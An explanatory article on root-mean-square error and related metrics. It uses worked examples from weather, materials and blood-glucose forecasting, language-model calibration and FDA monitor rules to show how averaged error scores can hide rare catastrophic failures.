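# Root-mean-square error and rare catastrophic failures in AI evaluation

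## What root-mean-square error measures

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is a number that summarizes how far a system's predictions are from the true values. Some fields call it root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). Researchers use it to test AI systems that forecast weather, simulate materials or predict blood glucose, and they use closely related measures to test the confidence that language models state in their answers. RMSE is practical because it gives one figure, in the same units as the thing predicted, that researchers can use to rank systems. But the RMSE over a million cases can be much the same whether or not one of those cases went disastrously wrong, which makes it awkward to use as evidence of safety.

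An error, in this setting, is the difference between what a system predicted and the true value, on a case outside the data that its developers fitted it to. (Statisticians call the differences on the fitting data residuals. They tend to be smaller, and so they flatter the system.) Write $\hat y_i$ for the prediction in case $i$, $y_i$ for the true value and $n$ for the number of cases. The mean absolute error (MAE), the mean squared error (MSE) and the RMSE are then

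$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat y_i-y_i|,\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

Suppose a system forecasts the temperature on five days and misses by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 degrees. The misses add up to 10, so the MAE is 2 degrees. Their squares add up to 40, so the MSE is 8 and the RMSE is the square root of 8, about 2.83 degrees. Five misses of 2 degrees would have the same MAE but an RMSE of 2 degrees, because squaring gives the error of 6 extra weight. Taking the root converts squared degrees back into degrees without changing which of two systems has the lower error.

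No day in the example had an error near 2.83, and very different sets of errors can produce the same RMSE. The MSE equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors (their average squared distance from their own average). If the system was too warm on all five days, its average error is 2 and the variance is 4, so the MSE is 4 + 4 = 8. A system that was exactly 2.83 degrees too warm every day would have the same RMSE but no variance, and its users could correct it by subtracting 2.83 from each prediction.

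### Why squaring became standard

The main justification comes from probability. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, sets it out for earth scientists. Assume that the errors are independent of one another and that all of them follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability density of a single error $e$ is then proportional to $e^{2}$ in the exponent, $\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$. Independence means that the densities of all $n$ errors multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

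$$\log L=-n\log\sigma-\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2.$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, the density that a model assigns to the observed data. For any given $\sigma$, the predictions affect only the last term, so the model with the smallest sum of squares has the highest likelihood. If there is no prior reason to favour any model, the one with the lowest MSE is therefore the most likely.

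If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails, the density falls with $|e|$ rather than $e^2$, and the same steps lead to the model with the lowest MAE. This is why Hodson holds that "neither metric is inherently better". Hodson traces the dispute to the eighteenth century. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared error is optimal for normal errors, but he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

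The frequency of very large errors depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the RMSE determines the whole distribution. About 95% of errors are smaller than twice the RMSE, and an error of more than six times the RMSE occurs about twice in a billion cases. With Laplace errors and the same RMSE, an error that large occurs about once in 4,800 cases, roughly a hundred thousand times as often. A reader who wants to know about disasters therefore needs both the RMSE and the shape of the distribution, but published scores usually omit the shape.

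A separate argument for squaring concerns what it rewards. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, uses the term scoring function for a rule that gives a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, which evaluators then average over cases. Squared error is one such rule. If $Y$ is the unknown outcome and $x$ the forecast, the expected penalty is

$$E[(Y-x)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(E[Y]-x)^2.$$

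A forecaster cannot change the variance of the outcome. The other term is zero when $x$ equals the mean, so the mean is the best forecast under squared error. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below.

The mean and median of a lopsided quantity can be far apart. If there is a 90% chance of a dry day and a 10% chance of 50 mm of rain, the mean is 5 mm and the median is 0. Forecasting 5 mm has an expected squared error of 225, against 250 for forecasting no rain. The expected absolute errors are 9 and 5, so that measure favors forecasting no rain. A forecaster scored by squared error therefore has to take account of the rare downpour, which one scored by absolute error can ignore. But a forecast of 5 mm matches neither possible outcome, and it wouldn't warn anyone of the downpour.

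Gneiting illustrates the mismatch with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. A "statistician" who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had much lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The problem was scoring mean forecasts by absolute error, since a forecaster who knew the process and gave the best forecast for absolute error scored 0.86. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) likewise argues that scoring by absolute error is incoherent when forecasters have reported means.

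Neither justification takes harm into account. The likelihood argument concerns which model best explains the data, and the argument about means concerns which forecast has the lowest expected squared penalty. Practical advice often does link the choice of RMSE to harm. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) recommends MAE where extreme deviations are anomalies that should not dominate, and RMSE where large errors are "operationally dangerous failures". It compares the two measures on California house prices and household electricity use, both of which contain rare extreme values. RMSE was 0.51 and MAE was 0.33 for house prices, compared with 0.040 and 0.022 for electricity use.

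Those gaps do show that RMSE reacts to extremes. For normal errors centred on zero, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE, and for Laplace errors about 1.41 times. The ratios here are roughly 1.5 and 1.9, so the errors were more uneven than under either distribution. People are advised to choose RMSE for data like these, but they can't infer the worst cases from it by assuming that the errors are normal. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against interpreting single summary scores in isolation.

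### Where AI evaluation uses it

*Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) scores weather forecasts mainly by their RMSE against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, weighting each grid point by the area it covers. For materials, Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026), in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, call the RMSE of the predicted forces between atoms "a first measure of the quality of a model". Training also minimises this error, along with the RMSE of the energies. *MetaboNet-Bench* uses RMSE, among other measures, to score forecasts of blood glucose up to an hour ahead for people with type 1 diabetes.

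Language models mostly produce text, so there is often no numerical error to square. Evaluators can, however, ask a model how confident it is. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence, about 80% are right. To compute the root-mean-square calibration error, evaluators sort the answers by stated confidence and divide them into groups, or bins. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then square the gaps, average the squares with each bin weighted by its size, and take the root. With $k$ bins, the formula in *AssertBench* (2025), which uses bins of 50 answers, amounts to

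$$\text{calibration error}=\sqrt{w_1g_1^2+w_2g_2^2+\dots+w_kg_k^2},$$

where $g_1$ is the gap in the first bin, $w_1$ is the share of all the answers that fall in it, and so on for the other bins. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, apply this measure to a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. On the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top entry in late November 2026 answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 percentage points.

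The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the MSE of the stated probabilities, where the true value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) used it to compare 15 language models on 200 four-choice questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

Calibration error and the Brier score both measure how well confidence matches accuracy, and a model can do very well on them while making a terrible mistake. If a model gives 50 medical answers, each with 98% confidence, and 49 are right but one recommends a fatal dose, its calibration error is zero, because 49 out of 50 is 98%. Its Brier score is 0.0196, close to the perfect score of zero. Both figures would be the same if the wrong answer had only misspelt a drug name.

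### Large, rare and harmful errors

The severity of a failure is how much harm it does, which may differ from the numerical size of the error. The example depends on this distinction, which the word "error" tends to blur. The tail of a set of results is the small share of cases with the largest errors or the worst harm. A catastrophic failure is one that does so much harm that many good results do not make up for it. People have to set that threshold for each use, because it can't be calculated from the errors alone.

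In blood glucose prediction, errors of the same size can differ in severity. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026) gives the normal range as 70 to 180 mg/dL. Levels below that range are called hypoglycaemia, which can cause confusion, accidents, seizures and, rarely, death. If a system predicts 100 when the true value is 60, it misses a dangerous low that the patient could have treated with sugar. If it predicts 260 when the true value is 300, it still correctly shows that the patient's glucose is far too high. Both errors are 40 mg/dL, so each adds 1,600 to the sum of squares. *Intelligent glucose management in hospitalized patients* measures the two properties separately, using RMSE and MAE for the size of errors and a chart called the Clarke error grid for their severity.

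An error's rarity, size and harm can vary separately. A weather app that runs five degrees too warm every day makes large, frequent errors that do most users little harm. A software agent that deletes a customer's records once in ten thousand tasks fails rarely but very harmfully, and the failure has no numerical size until an evaluator assigns one. If the evaluator records 1 for every failed task and 0 for every success, the deletion counts the same as a task that failed because of a missing semicolon. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but this protects against harm only to the extent that more harmful failures are recorded as larger errors.

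Some specialists already treat a good RMSE as partial evidence. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares AI and physics-based weather models, calls competitive scores on RMSE and other standard measures "necessary but not sufficient" for AI forecasts. The evidence on extreme weather is mixed. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that three AI models had a lower wind RMSE over all cases than a leading physics-based model but did worse on record winds. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that AI did better on record heat.

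Anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system therefore needs to know what they can conclude from a low RMSE about the worst cases, including cases the test did not contain. If they can conclude too little, they also need to know what evaluators should report, and whether to report it instead of the RMSE or alongside it.

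## How squaring magnifies a large error and averaging dilutes it

In the five-day temperature example, the one miss of 6 degrees contributed 36 of the 40 squared degrees, or 90% of the MSE. Suppose the same system missed by 6 degrees on one day of a year and by 1 degree on the other 364. The squared errors would add up to 400, making the MSE about 1.10 and the RMSE about 1.05 degrees. The bad day would contribute only 9% of the MSE, and someone who saw only the RMSE would have no reason to suspect a 6-degree miss.

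To put this generally, let one case out of $n$ have an error of size $M$, and let $r$ be the RMSE of all the other cases. Then

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{(n-1)r^2+M^2}{n}=r^2+\frac{M^2-r^2}{n}.$$

The large error contributes $M^2/n$ to the MSE. Doubling $M$ quadruples this contribution, and doubling the number of cases, $n$, halves it. An error therefore has to be about $\sqrt n$ times as large as the others to double the MSE. That is 100 times as large in a test of 10,000 cases and 1,000 times as large in a test of a million.

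### Two models compared

Model A makes 9,999 errors of 1 and one error of 50. Model B makes 10,000 errors of 1.15.

| | MAE | RMSE | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.005 | 1.118 | 50 |
| Model B | 1.150 | 1.150 | 1.15 |

A has a lower RMSE than B, so it ranks higher by that metric. But if an error of 50 is a catastrophe and an error of 1.15 is barely worse than an error of 1, most people would rather use B.

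A single error of 50 makes up 0.01% of A's cases and 0.5% of its total absolute error, but squaring raises its share to 20% of the sum of squares, as much as 2,500 errors of 1. B still has the higher RMSE because its ordinary errors are each slightly larger than A's. Over 9,999 cases, this difference adds about 3,225 to B's sum of squares, while A's one failure adds 2,500 to A's. The ranking would flip if A's worst error were 57 instead of 50. Under MAE, that error would have to be more than 1,501 for the ranking to flip.

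If a test of a million cases still contained only one error of 50, A's RMSE would be 1.001, because the additional successes dilute the single failure. A larger test doesn't have this effect when failures recur at a steady rate. If A fails once in 10,000 cases on average, a million cases contain about 100 failures and the RMSE stays near 1.118. With a failure rate of $p$, the long-run MSE is $(1-p)r^2+pM^2$, where $r$ is the RMSE on ordinary cases and $M$ is the size of the error in a failure. Failures therefore contribute $pM^2$. An error of 50 that occurs once in a million cases on average adds 0.0025 to the long-run MSE, however large the test.

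Failures raise the RMSE noticeably if they are common enough. Morrow, Gardner and Deringer (2022), in *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials*, discuss two hypothetical models of the energies of atoms in a material. One is reasonably accurate everywhere. The other is extremely accurate on 90% of cases and poor on the remaining 10%, which in their view makes it invalid for simulation. The failing model has the lower median error, but its RMSE and MAE are higher. The RMSE comparison depends on the failure rate. Suppose the steady model always has errors of 1, while the other has errors of 0.1 when it works and 10 when it fails. The failing model has the higher RMSE only if it fails in more than about 1% of cases. If it fails in 0.1% of them, its RMSE is 0.33, which makes it look three times as accurate as the steady model.

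*Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (Pernot, Huang and Savin, 2020) compares the errors of a machine-learning model and MP2, a standard approximation in quantum chemistry, on the energies of 6,211 small molecules. The machine-learning model had a slightly lower MAE (1.26 against 1.31 kcal/mol) but a much higher RMSE (2.44 against 1.67), so squaring reversed the ranking. It came within 1 kcal/mol of the reference value for 65% of the molecules, against 46% for MP2, but its largest 5% of errors started at 4.7 kcal/mol, against 3.35 for MP2. Pernot and colleagues write that the choice depends on whether the user accepts a small percentage of large errors. RMSE was informative here because that percentage, though small, was hundreds of times the failure rate of Model A.

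### Different errors with the same RMSE

Very different sets of 10,000 errors have an RMSE of 1.118:

| Errors | MAE | RMSE ÷ MAE | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 errors of 1.118 | 1.118 | 1.00 | 1.118 |
| Model A | 1.005 | 1.11 | 50 |
| Normally distributed errors | 0.892 | 1.25 | typically about 4.4 |
| Five errors of 50, the rest zero | 0.025 | 44.7 | 50 |
| One error of 111.8, the rest zero | 0.011 | 100 | 111.8 |

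Since evaluators often report the MAE as well, it is natural to ask whether the ratio of the two measures can tell these sets apart. Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, gives the identity that explains the ratio:

$$\text{RMSE}^2=\text{MAE}^2+\operatorname{Var}(|e|),$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(|e|)$ is the variance of the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs. The ratio is 1 if all errors are the same size, and it rises as their sizes become more uneven. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error* (2022) recommends using it to identify whether errors came from a distribution with light, normal or heavy tails. In the comparison of molecules this works well. The ratio was about 1.27 for MP2, close to the normal value of 1.25, and 1.94 for the machine-learning model with its many large errors.

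As a test for heavy tails, the ratio fails for Model A. Its value of 1.11 is below the value for a normal distribution, which would suggest that A's tail is unusually light. Nearly all of A's errors are the same size, so the variance would be zero without the failure, and one case in 10,000 cannot raise it much. The test also fails with more realistic errors. If A's 9,999 errors of 1 were instead normally distributed with an RMSE of 1, the ratio would rise to about 1.39, still slightly below the 1.41 of a Laplace distribution. Yet a Laplace distribution with the same RMSE would practically never produce an error of 50. An ordinary ratio therefore doesn't rule out a rare disaster, although a high one is good evidence that errors are uneven.

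### What a known RMSE guarantees

Some conclusions follow from the RMSE whatever the shape of the error distribution. For any set of $n$ cases,

$$\text{MAE}\le\text{RMSE}\le\text{maximum error}\le\sqrt n\times\text{RMSE}.$$

The RMSE is at least the MAE because the variance in Brassington's identity cannot be negative, and it is at most the maximum error because an average of squares cannot exceed the largest square. The largest square cannot exceed the sum of all the squares, which is $n\times\text{RMSE}^2$, so the maximum error is at most $\sqrt{n}\times\text{RMSE}$.

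For Model A, this limit is 111.8. The limit rises with the number of test cases, so a million cases with the same RMSE could include an error of 1,118.

The RMSE also limits how many errors can be large. Let $k$ be the number of errors of size $t$ or more. Each of them adds at least $t^2$ to the sum of squares, so

$$k\,t^2\le n\times\text{RMSE}^2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad\frac{k}{n}\le\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{t^2}.$$

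This is a version of Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability. For Model A and $t=50$, it limits the share of errors of 50 or more to 5 in 10,000, while the actual share in the test was 1 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day and its RMSE on those cases is also 1.118, the inequality allows up to 500 such errors every day. For Model B the same calculation gives 529, although B's largest error in the test was 1.15. The RMSE alone cannot give a tighter limit, because five errors of 50 and 9,995 errors of zero produce an RMSE of 1.118.

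A low enough RMSE can still be evidence of safety. To guarantee at most one error of size 50 or more in a million uses, the RMSE over those uses must be at most 0.05, a thousandth of the harmful error. In general, guaranteeing that at most a share $q$ of errors are of size $t$ or more requires an RMSE of at most $t\sqrt q$. Few systems will be that accurate relative to the errors that matter, but for those that are, the guarantee holds for any distribution of errors.

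The inequality allows up to one error in 36 to be at least six times the RMSE. Assuming normal errors lowers that figure to about two in a billion. An engineer who uses the smaller figure is relying almost entirely on that assumption, because a test of 10,000 cases contains no data that far from the centre to check it.

### Powers other than two

Squaring is one choice among many. Raise the size of each error to a power $p$, average the results and take the $p$-th root:

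$$\text{power mean}=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

This is the MAE when $p=1$ and the RMSE when $p=2$. A single error of size $M$ contributes $M^p/n$ to the average inside the brackets, so a higher $p$ gives it more weight relative to smaller errors, while the divisor $n$ stays the same.

| Power | Model A | Model B | Number of errors of 1 that equal one error of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
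| 1 (MAE) | 1.005 | 1.15 | 50 |
| 2 (RMSE) | 1.118 | 1.15 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 1.15 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.15 | 6.25 million |
| 8 | 15.8 | 1.15 | 39 trillion |
| 100 | 45.6 | 1.15 | about $10^{170}$ |

When the power $p$ is large, the largest error $M$ outweighs the other errors, and the power mean of $n$ errors is close to $M/n^{1/p}$. As $p$ grows, $n^{1/p}$ approaches 1, so the power mean approaches $M$.

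The ranking of A and B reverses at a power somewhere between 2 and 2.1. There are good reasons to choose exactly 2 if errors are normally distributed or if the forecast is meant to be a mean. *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?* (Chai and Draxler, 2014) adds a practical reason, which is that absolute values are awkward when a modeller needs to calculate how the score changes with the model's parameters. None of these reasons establishes how many small errors should count as much as one catastrophe.

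A fourth power would also give a tighter limit on the share of large errors. By the same argument as before, the share of errors of size $t$ or more is at most the average fourth power divided by $t^4$. For $t=50$, this limit is almost exactly 1 in 10,000 for Model A, which is the true share, and about 1 in 3.6 million for Model B. An evaluator who published the fourth-power mean next to the RMSE would therefore have separated the two models clearly. But a test may happen to contain none of the few worst cases, which is already a problem for RMSE and becomes a bigger one at higher powers, because they depend more on those cases.

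### Why the RMSE can change from test to test

Suppose Model A fails at random once in 10,000 cases on average, with an error of 50, and otherwise has errors of 1. Its long-run RMSE is 1.118. A test of 10,000 cases misses the failure with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%, and then gives an RMSE of 1.00. The chance of exactly one failure, which gives an RMSE of 1.118, is also about 37%. The remaining 26% of tests contain two or more failures, which raises the RMSE to at least 1.22 and ranks A behind B, so two careful teams could easily publish opposite rankings.

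Smaller tests are less accurate. With 1,000 cases, about 90% of tests would give an RMSE of 1.00 and the rest would give at least 1.87, so none could give the correct figure.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes how a sample average will often be far from the true average when rare events largely determine that average and the sample is too small to contain many of them. For the same reason, a sample will probably understate the variance. In the example, 37% of tests understate the RMSE and 26% overstate it, though the overstatements are larger.

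How fast the RMSE settles down depends on the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the spread comes from extreme values. For errors that average zero, it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the MSE. Writing $K$ for the kurtosis, the standard error of the MSE, as a proportion of the MSE, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{n}}.$$

Normal errors have a kurtosis of 3, so 20,000 cases are enough for a standard error of 1%. If A's errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, their kurtosis is about 401, and the same precision takes about four million cases. The molecule comparison by Pernot and colleagues fits this formula well. The machine-learning model's errors had a kurtosis of 29, and its RMSE had an uncertainty of 0.08 kcal/mol. For MP2, the kurtosis was 3.3 and the uncertainty was 0.02 kcal/mol.

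In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the kurtosis from the same test. In the 37% of tests where A doesn't fail, every error has a size of 1, so the estimated kurtosis is 1 and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. The evaluator can't tell from this result that the test may have missed a failure. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the test's own results, doesn't help either, because those results contain no failures.

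*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) suggests that this difficulty is common in real machine-learning errors. Pernot fitted a Student's t distribution to the errors in nine test sets of chemical and physical properties, each with 2,040 to 13,885 cases. This distribution looks like the normal curve but has thicker tails, and the parameter $\nu$ sets their thickness. If $\nu$ is 4 or less, the average fourth power of the error is infinite and the formula above no longer applies. If $\nu$ is 2 or less, the average square is infinite too, so a test has no finite long-run RMSE to estimate. The fitted value was below 4 in six of the nine sets and below 2 in two, although the fit was poor for one of those two. Of 33 materials datasets that appeared after the main study, Pernot judged more than five in six to have heavy-tailed squared errors.

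Real errors usually have some physical limit, so I would not take the infinite averages literally.

When errors have heavy tails, the RMSE from a few thousand cases can depend strongly on which extreme cases the sample contains. In simulations with 5,000 cases each, Pernot checked bootstrapped 95% intervals for calibration statistics based on averages of squared values. With the heaviest tails, the intervals contained the correct value only about 65% of the time.

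A few large errors can also determine how RMSE ranks forecasting methods. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a forecasting competition with 1,001 economic and business series. One analyst had declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE, but a re-examination found that five series largely determined the RMSE rankings. In Armstrong and Collopy's own tests on subsamples of about 20 series, RMSE rankings in one subsample had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those in another. Differences in units explain part of this, since a series measured in millions outweighs one measured in tens, and that wouldn't apply to a test with one common scale. The most consistent measure, with a correlation of 0.70, was the percentage of forecasts that beat a simple benchmark. It is consistent partly because it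 ignores the size of the errors, which makes it useless for detecting a disaster.

### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Environmental scientists have argued for two decades about whether this sensitivity to a few large errors is a fault. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, say it is, because RMSE depends on the variability of the errors and on $\sqrt n$ as well as on their average size. They consider MAE the "more natural" measure. In their example, several sets of four errors all have an MAE of 2, but the RMSE ranges from 2, when every error is 2, to 4, when one error is 8 and the other three are zero.

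In a later article, *Climate and Other Models May Be More Accurate Than Reported* (2017), Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura argue that squaring gives outliers more weight than they may deserve. They worry that policymakers who read RMSEs will underestimate how accurate climate models are. They want researchers to report the MAE and sample size, and to show the distribution of errors.

Chai and Draxler reply that the four-error example proves only that the two measures differ, since one could also find sets with the same RMSE and different MAEs. They prefer RMSE when errors are normally distributed, because it then describes the whole distribution, and they think its extra weight on large errors usually makes differences between models easier to see. They recommend using several measures and don't claim that RMSE is better in general.

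The RMSE can be as high as $\sqrt n\times\text{MAE}$, a ceiling that rises with the number of cases. But when Chai and Draxler simulated normal errors with a true RMSE of 1, the RMSE did not grow steadily with sample size. It ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 with four cases and settled at 1.00 with 100,000. *Statistical parameters for assessing environmental model performance related to sample size* (2022) found that RMSE tended to rise with sample size in tests of algorithms that interpret satellite images of the ocean, where the errors were lopsided. This is likely because small samples tend to miss the largest errors, as they do with Model A.

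The more important disagreement, I think, is about what an outlier is.

If a large error comes from a mistake in the data, squaring magnifies something that has nothing to do with the model. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, estimates that 5 to 10% of the values in a data set are typically wrong. He also recounts a calculation by the statistician John Tukey, which shows that for strictly normal errors, the MAE needs about 14% more data than the root-mean-square to estimate their spread equally well. The root-mean-square loses this advantage if only 0.18% of the errors come from a normal distribution three times as wide. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with recognizing that barely detectable departures from normality can have such large effects.

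These results are a strong argument against using RMSE to describe the bulk of the errors, but a weaker one when the concern is catastrophes, because robust methods play down those cases. Hampel accepts that such methods don't suit every purpose. His example is the average income of a population, where the extreme values are real and belong in the answer, and where he advises taking great care with the tails. He also advises treating strange values separately instead of throwing them away.

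Chai and Draxler suggest that it may be justifiable to leave out errors several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, especially in small samples. Hodson criticizes this, and also finds mean absolute error (MAE) inadequate when errors depart far from the assumed distribution. In a safety test, Chai and Draxler's rule would probably keep an error of 50 among errors of 1 but not an error of 10,000, so the worst failures would be the easiest to delete.

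Brassington recommends MAE where bad observations are likely, as in real-time forecasting, but says RMSE might be preferable where there is a large sample of checked observations and large model errors matter. A safety evaluation should normally fit the second case, because evaluators can investigate an extreme result and find out whether the system or the data was at fault.

Even then, Model A has a better RMSE than Model B, 1.118 against 1.150. With MAE, A's lead is wider, at 1.005 against 1.150. If the outlier is deleted, A scores exactly 1, the same as a model that never fails.

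## When equal errors do unequal harm

In the comparison of Models A and B, an error of 50 was catastrophic by assumption. An evaluator who treats RMSE as a measure of harm makes the stronger assumption that harm grows with the square of the error. An error twice as large would then do four times the damage, regardless of the true value and whether the prediction was too high or too low.

For small errors there is a decent argument for this. Suppose harm is a smooth function $h(e)$ of the error $e$, and that it reaches its lowest point, zero, when the error is zero. The slope of the curve at that point is zero too, so close to it

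$$h(e)\approx\tfrac12\,h''(0)\,e^2,$$

where $h''(0)$ measures how sharply the curve bends upward. But the approximation only works near zero, and catastrophic errors are rarely near zero. It also breaks down where harm jumps at a threshold. And if the curve bends much more sharply for some cases than for others, a plain average of squares gives them the wrong weights even when every error is small.

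### Blood glucose

In the earlier example of two 40 mg/dL errors, predicting 100 when the true level is 60 hides a dangerous low, while an error of the same size at a high level, such as 200, would rarely endanger a patient. The direction of the error also matters. If the true level is 60, a prediction of 20 is also off by 40, but a patient who acts on it will eat sugar, which is the right treatment, though they may eat too much.

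Diabetes researchers separate such cases with a standard tool, the Clarke error grid. The grid plots predicted glucose levels against true ones and is divided into five zones according to the treatment that a prediction would lead to. *Noninvasive Continuous Glucose Monitoring Using Multimodal Near-Infrared, Temperature, and Pressure Signals* gives the numerical limits of zone A, and *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* describes the dangerous zones.

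| Zone | Meaning | Example: true → predicted (mg/dL) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accurate: within 20%, or both values below 70 | 350 → 290 | 3,600 |
| B | More than 20% off, but without harmful consequences | 400 → 260 | 19,600 |
| C | May lead to unnecessary treatment | 150 → 270 | 14,400 |
| D | Misses a low or a high by predicting a normal level | 60 → 100 | 1,600 |
| E | Mistakes a low for a high, or a high for a low | 60 → 200 | 19,600 |

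The zone D prediction has the smallest squared error in the table. The zone E prediction, which could lead someone with low blood sugar to take insulin and lower it further, has the same squared error as the one in zone B. Raising the errors to a higher power would not help, because any measure that depends only on the size of the error, and rises with it, rates the error of 60 in zone A as worse than the more harmful error of 40 in zone D. Using percentage errors solves part of the problem, since 40 is 67% of 60 but only 20% of 200. However, predictions of 20 and 100 still have the same percentage error when the true value is 60.

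The grid is crude too, because its ratings jump at zone boundaries while risk rises gradually. A prediction of 84 falls in zone A if the true level is 71 and in zone D if it is 69, although no doctor would think the second case much worse. Khadem and colleagues recommend choosing measures according to what the model is for, because predictions can be numerically accurate but unsafe, or inaccurate but clinically acceptable.

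The pediatric study tested forecasts for 60 young patients whose pumps adjust their insulin automatically. For predictions ten minutes ahead, the average RMSE per patient was 8.5 mg/dL. On average, 98.6% of predictions fell in zone A, 1.1% in zone B and 0.32% in zone D. Nearly all the zone D errors were missed lows, the kind of error patients have most reason to fear. With a prediction every five minutes, or 288 a day, even this very accurate model would make about one zone D error a day.

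*MetaboNet-Bench* scored eight models on glucose forecasts 30 minutes ahead, using RMSE and a newer grid from the Diabetes Technology Society, whose zones C to E cover the riskier errors. Gluformer, a neural network built for glucose, and ridge regression, a simple linear method, had almost the same RMSE, at 21.97 and 22.03 mg/dL. But ridge regression had 28% more predictions in zones C to E (0.82% of its total, compared with 0.64% for Gluformer). The test was large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. At one prediction every five minutes, the difference is about one extra risky prediction every two days.

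Someone who picked a model from this list by RMSE alone would still have chosen well. Ranking the eight models by RMSE gives the same order as ranking them by their share of risky predictions, apart from a tie at the top. Risky errors made up 0.5% to 2.6% of the predictions, so they were common enough to affect the RMSE. The models that were worse at ordinary predictions were also worse at dangerous ones.

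The ranking changes at low glucose levels. Linear extrapolation, which extends the trend of the last 15 minutes in a straight line, had the worst overall RMSE of the eight, at 30.6, but the best RMSE in the lowest glucose range for forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead. Gneiting's argument about means probably explains this. The developers trained the strongest model, GluForecast, to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean. When most outcomes are in the normal range, the mean of the plausible outcomes is higher than a true low. Extrapolation isn't pulled towards that mean, so it follows a falling level down.

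The direction of errors also caused trouble for another model in the same test, the LSTM, an older type of neural network. Its RMSE of 20.06 was within 1% of GluForecast's 19.95, but it consistently predicted glucose levels that were too high, which hides lows. Its share of risky predictions was no higher than GluForecast's, so the grid totals did not reveal the bias either. The researchers found it by plotting the errors with their signs.

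### The US criteria for glucose monitors

American regulators face the same problem with the monitors that supply these models with data. An integrated continuous glucose monitor is a wearable sensor that can send its readings directly to other devices, including automated insulin pumps. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set accuracy requirements for such monitors in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), which added section 862.1355 to the federal regulations. The requirements don't mention RMSE or any other average error. Manufacturers must instead run a clinical study that compares readings with laboratory blood tests, and count how many readings are close enough:

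| Monitor's reading | Required share that is close | Required share that is not far off |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | over 85% within 15 mg/dL | over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | over 70% within 15% | over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | over 80% within 15% | over 99% within 40% |

Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20%. To allow for chance, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for each share must exceed its limit.

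FDA permits none of the grossest errors, those in zone E. When the monitor reads below 70, no matching blood test in the study may be above 180, and when the monitor reads above 180, no matching blood test may be below 70. FDA also limits errors about the trend. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies when the directions are reversed.

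These rules can reverse a ranking by RMSE. A monitor that is exactly right 9,999 times and once reads 190 mg/dL when blood glucose is 65 has an RMSE of 1.25 mg/dL, but it fails the accuracy requirements. Another monitor that always reads 10% too high meets all of them, even though its RMSE is at least 15 mg/dL if the patients' glucose averages 150.

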